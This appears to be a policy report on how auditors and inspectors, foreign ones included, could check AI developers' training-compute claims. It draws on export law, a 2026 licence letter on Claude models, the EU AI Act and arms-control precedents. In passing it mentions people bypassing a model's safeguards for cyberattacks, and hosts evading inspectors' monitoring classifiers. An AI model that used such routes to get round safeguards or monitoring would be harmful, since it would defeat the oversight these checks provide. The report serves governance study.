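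Before BIS refuses a license, it sends the applicant a letter giving its reasons. It then refuses the license 45 days later unless the applicant persuades it to change the decision. That is too long for an audit that has to report within a month, so the firm needs to identify any items that require a license before it picks its team.

A licence usually has conditions, and a technology control plan helps the developer meet them. Suppose a French engineer has a licence to see the cluster's network designs but not the chip designs. The plan might give him an account that opens only the network folder, name the room where he may read the files, and require an escort elsewhere on site. His colleagues would need a briefing on what they may discuss with him, because a careless answer in the canteen could count as a release of controlled data. The developer would keep records of his access and close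 his account when the audit ended.

Foreign-owned audit firms with a facility clearance already need a technology control plan, so they should have people who know how to run one. A small nonprofit might not have such people, and the licence itself may be less trouble for it than keeping one member out of meetings with the rest.

### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which briefly looked as if it would give model weights their own export control. The Federal Register lists it as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public can still comment. The rule created a new entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). The licence requirement applied worldwide,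 and BIS would presume that it should refuse every application (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025).

The example run used 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer would have needed a licence or an exception to send its weights to an auditor in London. The entry would not have covered a version that activated only a tenth of its parameters for each token. The legality of sending an auditor the weights thus depended on the compute figure that the auditor might be trying to check. A developer that understated its compute could also have used the false figure to avoid the export control.

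The "E" in 4E091 means that Commerce classified model weights as technology. This matters because BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* limits deemed exports to technology and source code, and leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. Weights resemble object code in that machines use them directly and people can't read them. Classifying them as technology would make it easier for a later rule to restrict who sees them inside the United States.

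The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies didn't have to comply until 15 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the rule rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it.

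Both can be right, because an agency can stop enforcing a rule by announcing that it will, but it normally has to publish another rule to remove the text from the regulations. Mayer Brown's wording suggests that Commerce had not published such a rule by the end of June 2026. In practice, 4E091 does not currently stop a developer from sharing weights. But if the text is still in the regulations, Commerce could start enforcing it faster than it could write a new control.

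### The letters to Anthropic

In June 2026 Commerce found that it could restrict a model more quickly with an is-informed letter, in which it notifies one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The letter can be confidential and doesn't require a new rule or a public comment period.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public, while a limited group could use Mythos 5 without some of Fable 5's safeguards.

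On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence for any foreign person anywhere to access Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Officials worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised these concerns, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

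Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, the public knew it only from descriptions by Anthropic and officials. Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected to the ban, saying it was hampering legitimate defensive work.

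Lutnick eased the restriction on 26 June. His second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model's use by a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. As written, the letter therefore allowed Anthropic's foreign engineers to use Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, which has more safeguards and was built for the public.

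On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. The company had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the models, and work with the government on how it released current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

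The episode lasted 18 days. For an auditor, the speed of the change is as worrying as the restriction itself, because a team that planned its access correctly could be in breach a day later. The company might not be allowed to explain why it had locked the team out.

### Does using a model count as receiving it?

A verifier who copies a checkpoint gets the model's weights, but one who only sends the model questions never sees its weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review argues that it is therefore a considerable stretch to treat questioning a model as a release of its technology, and that without a release Commerce had no authority to restrict foreigners' access inside the United States.

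The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued advisory opinions on cloud services in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The law firm Mayer Brown says companies have widely relied on them for the view that remote use is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The firm also considers Commerce's treatment of a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology to be new.

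Direct access to weights, however, is probably a release, according to the Harvard Law Review, because the weights and the architecture together make up the working model. This could affect OpenAI's embedded assessors, since an assessor who receives a copy of a checkpoint has the technology, while one who can only query it is in much the same position as a customer. The checkpoint tests in a compute audit need a copy, so a foreign verifier running them could not rely on the cloud opinions.

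The government would probably reply that someone can extract much of a model's value without its weights. In distillation, people send a model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. A government lawyer could reasonably ask why the law should treat a rival who copies a model's weights differently from one who reconstructs much of what the model does.

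Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to recovering source code from object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes do this, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation may be easier than recovering the source code of a large program. But it does show that a deemed export depends on what a person has received, not on what they could rebuild with enough effort. The risk of distillation also can't justify treating a single query as an export, and a developer can reduce that risk by limiting the number of queries an auditor makes.

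The government has a better argument under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the regulations. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 4801. Definitions*, the Act's definition of export "includes" shipments abroad and releases to foreign persons, so the list may not be complete. The regulations also state that they reflect only the part of the government's legal authority that Commerce has used. Congress may therefore have given Commerce more power than it uses in its current definitions, but a court could still hold Commerce to those definitions until it changes them.

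Another weakness of the letter was that it relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in named countries such as China and Russia, but applied to foreign persons from every country. A Canadian auditor in San Francisco, for example, is hard to connect with Chinese or Russian intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of what the models could do gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide requirement.

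Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was published software, because anyone could subscribe to it. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because if a customer doesn't receive the model by sending prompts and getting replies, selling subscriptions hasn't published it either.

Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would address the main dispute by letting BIS regulate remote access to items that the regulations cover. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. That is reasonable evidence, though legislators also write bills to confirm powers that an agency already claims. If the Act passed, remote testing by foreign auditors could require a licence even if nobody showed them the model's weights.

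On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, in the federal district court in Washington. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the directive restricted informational materials, which Congress has protected under a separate sanctions law. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, which gave it a strong argument that the case was moot. Legion could respond that Commerce had kept the right to reimpose it. A court that dismissed the case as moot would not have to decide whether using a model is an export.

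By mid-August 2026, Commerce had not written its new position into its basic definitions. Its definition of published information still dated from April 2024, and its definition of technology did not mention artificial intelligence or remote access. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set technical limits in a temporary class on the control list for items whose permanent status is undecided. Developers and auditors could at least read such a rule in advance.

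### A letter in the middle of an audit

Suppose ten auditors are halfway through checking the example run when the developer receives a letter with the same terms as Anthropic's. Six are US persons, including an Indian-born permanent resident. The other four are a Canadian on a work visa, a French engineer, a British engineer with Developed Vetting, and the Chinese-born Australian. The letter applies to foreign persons from every country, so all four need a licence to access the model.

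The two compute calculations could probably continue, because the letter restricts the model and not records of how the developer made it, such as chip counts, job dates and token totals. A careful company might let the four keep reading those records. It would have to stop them from opening checkpoints or weights and, if it accepted the government's reading of the law, from querying the model.

The test that re-runs part of the training is more vulnerable. Perhaps only two of the ten know how to do it. If nationality has nothing to do with who has that skill, the chance that at least one of them is foreign is:

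1 − (6/10 × 5/9) = 2/3

There is a 13% chance that both are foreign, which would stop the test. The firm could reduce this risk by having at least one US person who could take over each task involving weights or checkpoints.

A nervous developer might exclude the four completely. If the exclusion lasted as long as Anthropic's restriction, which covered 12 weekdays after the day the letter arrived, the team would lose 384 of its 960 working hours, assuming eight-hour days. The other six would also have to be careful what they told the four about the model, because describing technology aloud can be a release. Unlike Anthropic, the developer would know every auditor's nationality, so it could let the Americans keep working.

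The audit firm's own software could also give foreign auditors access to a restricted model. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that internal tools and automated agents might send requests to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without the user choosing either model. An audit team that uses AI to search millions of log entries could have this problem even if the restricted model came from a developer it wasn't auditing. The foreign auditors might have to stop using the tool, though they would still have full permission to read the logs.

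None of the four could get around the letter with a clearance. The British engineer's Developed Vetting means his own government trusts him, but he remains a foreign person under American law. An American clearance wouldn't satisfy the licence requirement either. The citizens on the team can continue because they are citizens, whether or not anyone has vetted them. The exemptions of 26 June likewise depended on a person's employer, not on a clearance, and an audit firm may not have been on the list of trusted partners.

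## Foreign and international inspectors

The British engineer in that audit team has Developed Vetting, and his country is one of America's closest allies. If the run had been a classified project, his own government could have vouched for him. An official from the EU AI Office would have authority under European law but little standing in Washington. A Chinese inspector would have no realistic chance of an American clearance, whatever his record. Outside AI, governments have admitted people in all of these positions, and they relied more on controlling what visitors could see when they trusted them less.

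### Non-citizens on an American team

A non-citizen can't hold an American security clearance. The nearest substitute is a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which a cleared audit firm can use for a non-citizen with rare skills. An LAA lets one person see specified classified information for one government contract. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a senior official at the agency that awarded the contract to approve the LAA.

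A firm checking a classified training run might want to use an Indian-born permanent resident who knows how to re-run part of it. She is a US person under export law but a foreigner under the rules on classified information.

Before an employer can apply for a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) for a foreign inspector, it needs permission to disclose the information to her. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, this must be a written decision by a US disclosure official or an export licence approved by the State Department, because an LAA doesn't authorise an export. The employer must also supply a technology control plan. The inspector then undergoes a Tier 5 investigation, the kind required for Top Secret, although an LAA gives access only up to Secret. Unlike some US citizens, she can't start on a temporary clearance while the investigation continues.

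A foreign inspector with a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) still may not see nine kinds of information. These include Top Secret and intelligence material, nuclear weapons data, communications security information, and most of what NATO or other governments supply. The exclusion most likely to affect a compute check covers anything that US officials have not approved for release to the inspector's country of citizenship, so her access depends partly on relations between the two countries. For example, an Indian citizen who has lived in California since she was six can't read job logs that US officials wouldn't show to the Indian government.

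The authorization ends with the project, and DCSA treats any access outside its scope as a compromise of classified information. This strict form of need to know would suit checking one declared training run better than searching for undeclared ones, because an inspector who found signs of a second cluster would have to stop until officials extended her access.

### Allied clearances

Countries that regularly exchange secrets sign general security agreements. Each promises to protect the other's information about as well as its own, to show it only to cleared people who need it, and to ask before passing it to a third country. Britain and the United States signed theirs in 1961. Under the agreement, American officials can rely on a British engineer's vetting without repeating it, but they don't have to share any information with the engineer.

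For a foreign employee on a NATO contract, DCSA requires a letter from the NATO contracting authority saying that the employee needs access. The employee's government must then confirm the clearance to the US government; a certificate brought to the site by the employee is not accepted as proof. After that, each site named in the letter needs its own visit request, so a check covering four data centres would need four requests. If the work goes to a foreign firm, its government must also confirm the firm's clearance every year.

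Accepting a clearance from an inspector's home government leaves the vetting to the government best placed to investigate him. But a British clearance is a judgement about loyalty to Britain. An American developer may worry that a British inspector will take what he learns home to a country that wants its own AI industry. He could do so without being disloyal to Britain. RUSI notes that a group of companies including BAE Systems has announced plans to design Britain's first "fully sovereign" frontier model.

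### British testers and American models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests unreleased American models without any of these procedures, since the models belong to companies and aren't classified. It relies on voluntary agreements with the developers (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026).

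UK AISI's access can go well beyond a customer's. OpenAI says that in 2025, for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, it gave the institute unreleased safeguard prototypes, model versions with certain guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. The institute could also read the reasoning of the models OpenAI uses as safety monitors. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access at various stages of a model's development. AISI says both companies gave it tools and details of safeguards that they don't publish. NIST (2025) describes this as joint work with CAISI, AISI's American counterpart.

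The institute was still getting special versions of models at the end of 2026. In December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, running without the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks, had both completed its hardest cyberattack test, which uses a simulated company network. The test had taken five months to design, build and secure. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours.

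Much less is public about the terms. When a member of Parliament asked about xAI's Grok in March 2026, the minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, refused to say which models the institute could test, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers have been more open when the news was good. In June one told the House of Lords that the institute had been able to test Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and in October Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These accounts concern models and their safeguards, so they are a precedent for giving foreigners deep access to a model, but not for letting them see the records behind a compute claim.

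The arrangement proved fragile when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. That doesn't fully explain the decision, since the institute had tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to selected American organisations (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

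Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The American side said it wanted to be sure the models were secure before sharing them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. The British government never confirmed that the institute had lost access to more than the one model.

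The testers were as trustworthy in September as they had been in August, and they needed the models just as much. A request from Washington was enough, without any change to export law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Narayan seemed to recognise this when Bloomberg asked him how long the new arrangement would last. He said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A compute audit with a month to report could lose more than half its time to a similar gap in access.

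### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act lets the European Commission demand records from a non-EU developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU. The developer must normally also appoint a representative there.

Article 91 lets the AI Office request documents and information. Developers must keep technical documentation that includes the compute used in training, the training time, the number of parameters and a description of the data, so officials could do much of the model calculation in Brussels without travelling. If the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can request access through a software interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

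Neither article gives officials a right to enter a data centre. They could demand an explanation of how a developer arrived at 27% utilisation, but they couldn't go to Texas and count the chips. A developer that had given false figures for both utilisation and tokens, like the one in the first section, could give the Commission the same figures, but it would also risk a fine for incorrect or misleading answers.

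Since 2 August 2026 those fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request information about security, because Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. To answer honestly, a developer would have to disclose where the weights are, who can access them and which defences are unfinished. That information could help a thief more than anything in a compute claim, so the developer has good reason to ask who will read it.

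Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. They may request only the information they strictly need, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. They can share it with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article requires security clearances for national officials who inspect the documentation of certain high-risk systems built by police, immigration or asylum authorities, but not for officials who inspect a frontier developer's records.

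The Commission can also appoint experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. They must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI developers, and work diligently and objectively. The Act's criteria don't include a security clearance. A professor from Munich with no ties to the industry could therefore qualify to read a Californian company's source code, though the company would probably want to know about her students and other research contracts.

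RUSI says developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Their reluctance makes sense, since a developer gets a chance to fix a weakness that AISI finds, whereas the same finding by the AI Office could become evidence for a fine. RUSI also points out that the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. The Commission can enforce a request for a particular document, but the informal help that AISI gets from engineers who want their model tested would be harder to compel.

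### Conflicting orders from Brussels and Washington

The AI Office's legal powers may also conflict with American law. Suppose a developer received a letter like the one sent to Anthropic in June 2026, which Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported, and the AI Office then asked to evaluate the same model under Article 92. The office's staff are foreign persons, so the developer would risk a European fine for refusing and American criminal penalties for agreeing without a licence.

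The developer would probably apply for the licence, offer the Commission any documents the letter didn't restrict, and ask for more time. The Commission has to set fines in proportion to the offence, so it would have trouble justifying a heavy fine for obeying another government's order. But the Act doesn't excuse a developer just because foreign law forbids it to comply.

The Commission could avoid part of the problem by appointing American experts. A US citizen in San Francisco could test the model without a licence. She could tell Brussels that it had failed a safety test, but she could not send the controlled technology needed to explain why. The Commission would have to take more of her report on trust, and some member states might object to depending on an American.

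The conflict is much narrower for a compute check, because the June letter didn't cover Anthropic's records of how it had made its models. An Article 91 request for Fable 5's training compute could probably have gone ahead throughout.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

American regulators demanded access to the audit records of Chinese companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors read working papers, the files in which auditors record what they checked and found. By 2021 more than 200 Chinese companies had American listings, but the board could not properly inspect their auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong.

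China's main objection was that the audit papers might contain state secrets. Rules issued in 2009 required auditors to keep the papers in China, and a securities law that took effect in March 2020 barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence there themselves. The rules protected the files of state oil companies and also those of Luckin Coffee, a café chain that had invented more than $300 million in sales. The objection was much more plausible for the oil companies, whose auditors may see unpublished details of reserves and pipelines.

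In December 2020 Congress passed a law to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years running. Congress later cut this period to two years. On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed a protocol under which the board could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese side. Its inspectors could read complete working papers, keep the information they needed, and interview the auditors. They could view some sensitive details, such as personal data, but not take them away. Chinese regulators gave a slightly different account, saying that the inspectors would get the papers through them and that they would take part in the interviews.

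More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They examined eight audits and found serious deficiencies in seven, meaning the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. The board called the results unacceptable but said they resembled those of other first inspections around the world. In December 2022 it declared that it had complete access.

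If 30 people had worked 40 hours a week in Hong Kong for the whole period, they would have spent 10,800 hours, or 1,350 per audit. The outside team that investigated OpenAI's agents had 144 hours on site. The Hong Kong figure is only a rough maximum for 30 people and includes separate investigations, but it gives some idea of how much work a first inspection takes even when the host cooperates.

The most sensitive files may also have been gone before the inspectors arrived. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited reasons such as cost and low trading volumes, but leaving would eventually put their audits out of the board's reach. Chinese rules also require companies to get official approval before giving an auditor documents that contain state secrets, so some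 secrets may never enter the working papers.

Several terms of the protocol would suit a compute check. Verifiers could choose which jobs to examine, read the files in a third location, and leave the most sensitive files behind. But China agreed only when its companies stood to lose access to American investors. The EU has similar leverage over a developer that wants European customers, but would have little over a state laboratory that sells nothing abroad.

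### Chemical weapons inspectors

A government will not give security clearances to inspectors from a rival power, even with a trading ban in place. Arms control treaties avoid this problem by letting the host refuse individual inspectors, binding those it accepts to secrecy, and allowing it to cover sensitive items during inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, set up an international organisation in The Hague with its own inspectors. The organisation sends every member state a list of the inspectors' names, nationalities and ranks, with a description of their qualifications. A state has 30 days to reject anyone on the list and doesn't have to give a reason. Anyone it doesn't reject in that time counts as accepted. A state can also reject an inspector later, but it can't remove someone from an inspection it already knows is coming. If a state rejects so many people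 that inspections suffer, the organisation's executive council takes up the matter.

Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. They should ask only for what their task requires and may not record unrelated information they come across.

The treaty's rules on managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see while still letting them make the check, are most detailed for challenge inspections. These are short-notice visits that one state requests because it suspects another of cheating. The measures carry over to a data centre better than one might expect:

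| What the chemical treaty allows | Possible equivalent in a compute check |
|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Clearing research notes and wiping whiteboards |
| Covering sensitive equipment | Hiding network cabling but leaving chip labels visible |
| Logging off computers | Letting the host's staff operate the screen that shows job logs |
| Testing samples only for listed chemicals and their traces | Reporting only whether a run exceeded the agreed limit |
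| Letting inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter | Letting inspectors choose racks and hours at random |
| Admitting only individual inspectors to certain areas | Letting one inspector read code on behalf of the team |

The host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered isn't evidence of a violation. This duty matters more than any item in the table, because without it the host could easily hide a violation under a shroud.

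Random choice can reveal a lot from a small sample. The hidden run in the 100,000-chip example would use about a quarter of the site's annual chip-hours. If inspectors picked ten hours of chip time at random from the whole year, the chance that at least one belonged to the run would be:

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

If the run used only 1% of the chip-hours, perhaps because the developer had spread it over many sites, the chance would fall to about 10%. In both cases the inspectors would also have to recognise the run, which is much harder than recognising nerve gas.

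The precedent is weaker than it looks on paper because no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody had tested these measures against a government under real suspicion. Inspectors had made thousands of routine visits, but mostly to sites the host had declared.

### The pipes in a centrifuge hall

Uranium enrichment is a closer match for AI, because the evidence inspectors need can itself be secret. A centrifuge plant spins uranium gas to separate its isotopes. Hundreds or thousands of machines, linked by pipes into groups called cascades, each enrich the gas a little further. An operator could make weapons-grade uranium instead of reactor fuel by changing the connections, so inspectors needed to see the pipes. But the arrangement of pipes and machines also showed how a plant achieved its performance, and operators feared that this information would help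 other countries build one.

From 1980 to 1983, six countries with centrifuge programmes or an interest in the technology worked on this problem with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, the European nuclear authority. They settled on limited-frequency unannounced access, under which inspectors would work mostly outside the cascade halls, weighing and sampling the uranium going in and coming out. At a typical plant, they could also ask without warning to enter a hall four to 12 times a year, and the operator would have to let them in within two hours. Inside, they would look for changes to the pipes and other signs of higher enrichment.

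Two hours' notice gave staff time to cover sensitive parts but not to reconnect a cascade. The limit on visits reduced how much any inspector could learn. Cheating between visits would still have been a large risk, because the operator never knew when the next visit would come.

A state can also refuse IAEA inspectors, which can seriously weaken inspections. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. The agency said they made up about a third of its core group for the country and included some of its top enrichment experts. It protested, but the inspectors couldn't go back. The right to refuse is meant to keep out spies, but a government can just as easily use it to keep out the inspectors most likely to detect violations.

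### Inspectors who read code

Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They assume that both governments want the agreement to work but that either might use its full resources to cheat. The paper argues that more intrusive access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready yet.

The most intrusive example is their proposal to give inspectors temporary access to code to help interpret power data. Suppose inspectors can measure how much power a group of chips uses but can't tell training from customer traffic. The host lets them read the code for several declared jobs and watch those jobs run. This lets the inspectors correctly label power readings as training or ordinary use, on the same chips and software that they will monitor later. They can use the labeled readings to build a classifier, a program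 that sorts new readings into the same categories, and then give up their access to the code.

The host could try to defeat the classifier by showing the inspectors ordinary code and later running something written to look different. Even honest engineers change their code constantly, and every big change could make the classifier less reliable. The inspectors would then have to come back, so temporary access might become frequent access.

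Scher and Thiergart also recommend staff interviews and whistleblower programmes, which have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. An interview limited to questions about dates and chips may reveal less than a file. But under the PCAOB protocol, Chinese officials expected to take part in interviews, and an engineer is unlikely to mention an undeclared training run in front of a government official.

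The number of inspectors could become a problem too. The paper warns that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might have to be monitored, because developers can spread one training run over many places. A country with a million AI chips could have 200 sites of that size. If four inspectors spent two weeks a year at each, and each inspector could manage 25 weeks of visits:

inspectors needed = 200 × 4 × 2 ÷ 25 = 64

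Only a few of the 64 might understand frontier training code well enough to judge it. A host could reject those few and still seem generous by admitting everyone else.

Finding people whom both sides accept would also be hard. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could act as an honest broker on technical questions, since it belongs to neither AI superpower. Beijing may disagree, because the White House can interrupt the institute's access to American models with a request. There is also little sign, at least in Washington, of the political will that Scher and Thiergart assume. When Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for common global principles in September 2026, President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

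### Copied weights and remembered code

A model that an inspector could copy and carry off is better compared to the design of a centrifuge than to a centrifuge hall, so the risk of copying is not a decisive reason to reject the nuclear precedent. People have copied centrifuge designs. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to the enrichment company Urenco. He was an employee with a low-level clearance, not an inspector, and he translated secret documents about Urenco's centrifuges. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with what he had learned, and Pakistan enriched its first uranium in 1978.

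Pakistan still had to buy parts, build machines and learn to run them, which took more than two years and gave other governments some chance to interfere. A thief with a model's weights and the software to run them could use the model as soon as they found enough chips. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection would move the two terabytes in the earlier example in about 27 minutes. The damage from one lapse would therefore come much faster and be irreversible.

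On the other hand, nobody can steal weights just by looking at them, whereas the centrifuge operators had to worry about what a trained inspector might see. The danger to weights comes from storage devices, network connections and accounts, which a host can control without knowing whether the inspector is honest. The host could search visitors, provide the only computers they may use, and keep those computers off the network that holds the weights. It would also have to close every account afterwards. Hurel and colleagues list access that persists after an evaluation among the main risks of letting outsiders in, along with model theft. They were considering private evaluators, but an account left open after a government inspection would be at least as dangerous.

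Inspectors could memorize valuable details of code and training configurations, and a search at the door wouldn't find them. A better optimizer or an unusual way of dividing work between chips may fit into a few sentences, and an inspector skilled enough to check it is also skilled enough to remember it. The five years of secrecy required of chemical inspectors would probably outlast the value of most such ideas. But a developer could hardly enforce that promise against someone who had gone home to a government that wanted the information, especially as international inspectors normally have immunity for their official work.

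Managed access carries over well to counting chips and reading selected job logs, but less well to reading code. It would fail for any check that required inspectors to remove a model checkpoint from the site, so proposals for re-running training depend on a data centre that both sides trust.

The two-hour rule would also be much less useful for AI training. Reconnecting a cascade takes far longer than two hours, but an operator can stop a training run in minutes, save a checkpoint elsewhere and start serving customers on the same chips. Inspectors who arrived after the switch would find an ordinary data centre. They would need evidence that the operator couldn't quickly alter, such as readings from their own power meters or sealed cameras. With those in place, a surprise visit could still catch an operator that had tampered with the meters or moved chips in and out between inspections.

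## Dividing access by need to know

An inspector whom both sides accept still does not need to see everything at the site. US defence and intelligence agencies limit access by dividing information into compartments, each with a list of people allowed to see it. Anyone not on the list is excluded, whatever their clearance level. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods. The Defense Department's special access programmes protect other secrets in a similar way, such as the technology inside a new weapon.

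### Getting in and out of a compartment

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) requires anyone given access to have a final clearance, a demonstrated need to know, and eligibility for the particular programme. Suppose the CAISI engineer now has her Top Secret clearance, and the department is training a model inside a special access programme. Before she can check the model's compute, someone already in the programme has to nominate her and explain on a form why she needs access. Security staff then check her clearance and her answers to a questionnaire, and an official called the access approval authority decides. If he refuses, he must give his reasons to her nominator, who can try again with a better justification.

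She signs an agreement before anyone briefs her on what the programme protects. Some programmes also have a fixed number of places, so she may have to wait for somebody to leave.

The work happens in an accredited room, which officials inspect at least every three years. Only people on the programme's list may enter without an escort. People generally leave their phones outside, though they may bring in a simple step counter. The room also has procedures for searching bags on the way in and out. If several programmes share a building and not everyone belongs to all of them, each needs its own area with its own access control.

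When she no longer needs the access, a security officer debriefs her. She returns any material, and the officer reminds her that her duty of secrecy continues. The same normally happens if she goes elsewhere for more than 180 days and doesn't need the access there.

The Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012) sets out the rules for intelligence compartments. Rank and job title don't establish a need to know, and a consultant may see only what their contract specifies. Someone with one specific task can get access for up to 180 days. Officials set the end date at the start, and anyone who wants more time must get approval before that date. Temporary access of this kind would suit an auditor well.

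Most of these practices have a civilian equivalent:

| Government practice | Equivalent in a compute check |
|---|---|
| Named list for each programme | Contract annex saying who may see which item |
| Official who decides need | Access officer whom the regulator and the developer choose together |
| Agreement and briefing before access | Signed undertaking and a short session on what is secret |
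| Accredited room without phones | Reading room with the records on an offline computer |
| Roster and visitor records | Log of every file opened |
| Briefing out | Closing accounts, returning notes and repeating the continuing duties |

The official who decides who needs to know is the hardest part of a special access programme to copy. That official works for the owner of the secrets, who normally wants the work done. A developer under audit may not want the audit done, so it shouldn't make the final decision on what its auditors need to know.

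### Source code in court

American courts often have to let one company's experts read a competitor's secrets. In a patent case, the experts may need to see source code to tell whether a product uses someone else's invention. The judge can issue a protective order setting who may read the code and how. Parties in the Northern District of California, the federal court for Silicon Valley, can adapt its model order, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*.

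Under its optional terms for source code, the owner puts the code in a secured room, on a secured computer that isn't connected to the internet or other machines. Visitors can read and search the code but not copy it to a device. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure they don't record or transmit anything. The visiting side keeps a record of everyone who inspects the code.

The side that wants to use an expert has to name them in advance, in a request that includes their CV and lists everyone who has employed or paid them for work in their field over the past five years. The expert can't be someone who works, has worked or expects to work for either party or its competitors. The owner of the information has 14 days to object. If the owner objects and talks fail, the other side can ask the judge for permission, and the owner has to prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need.

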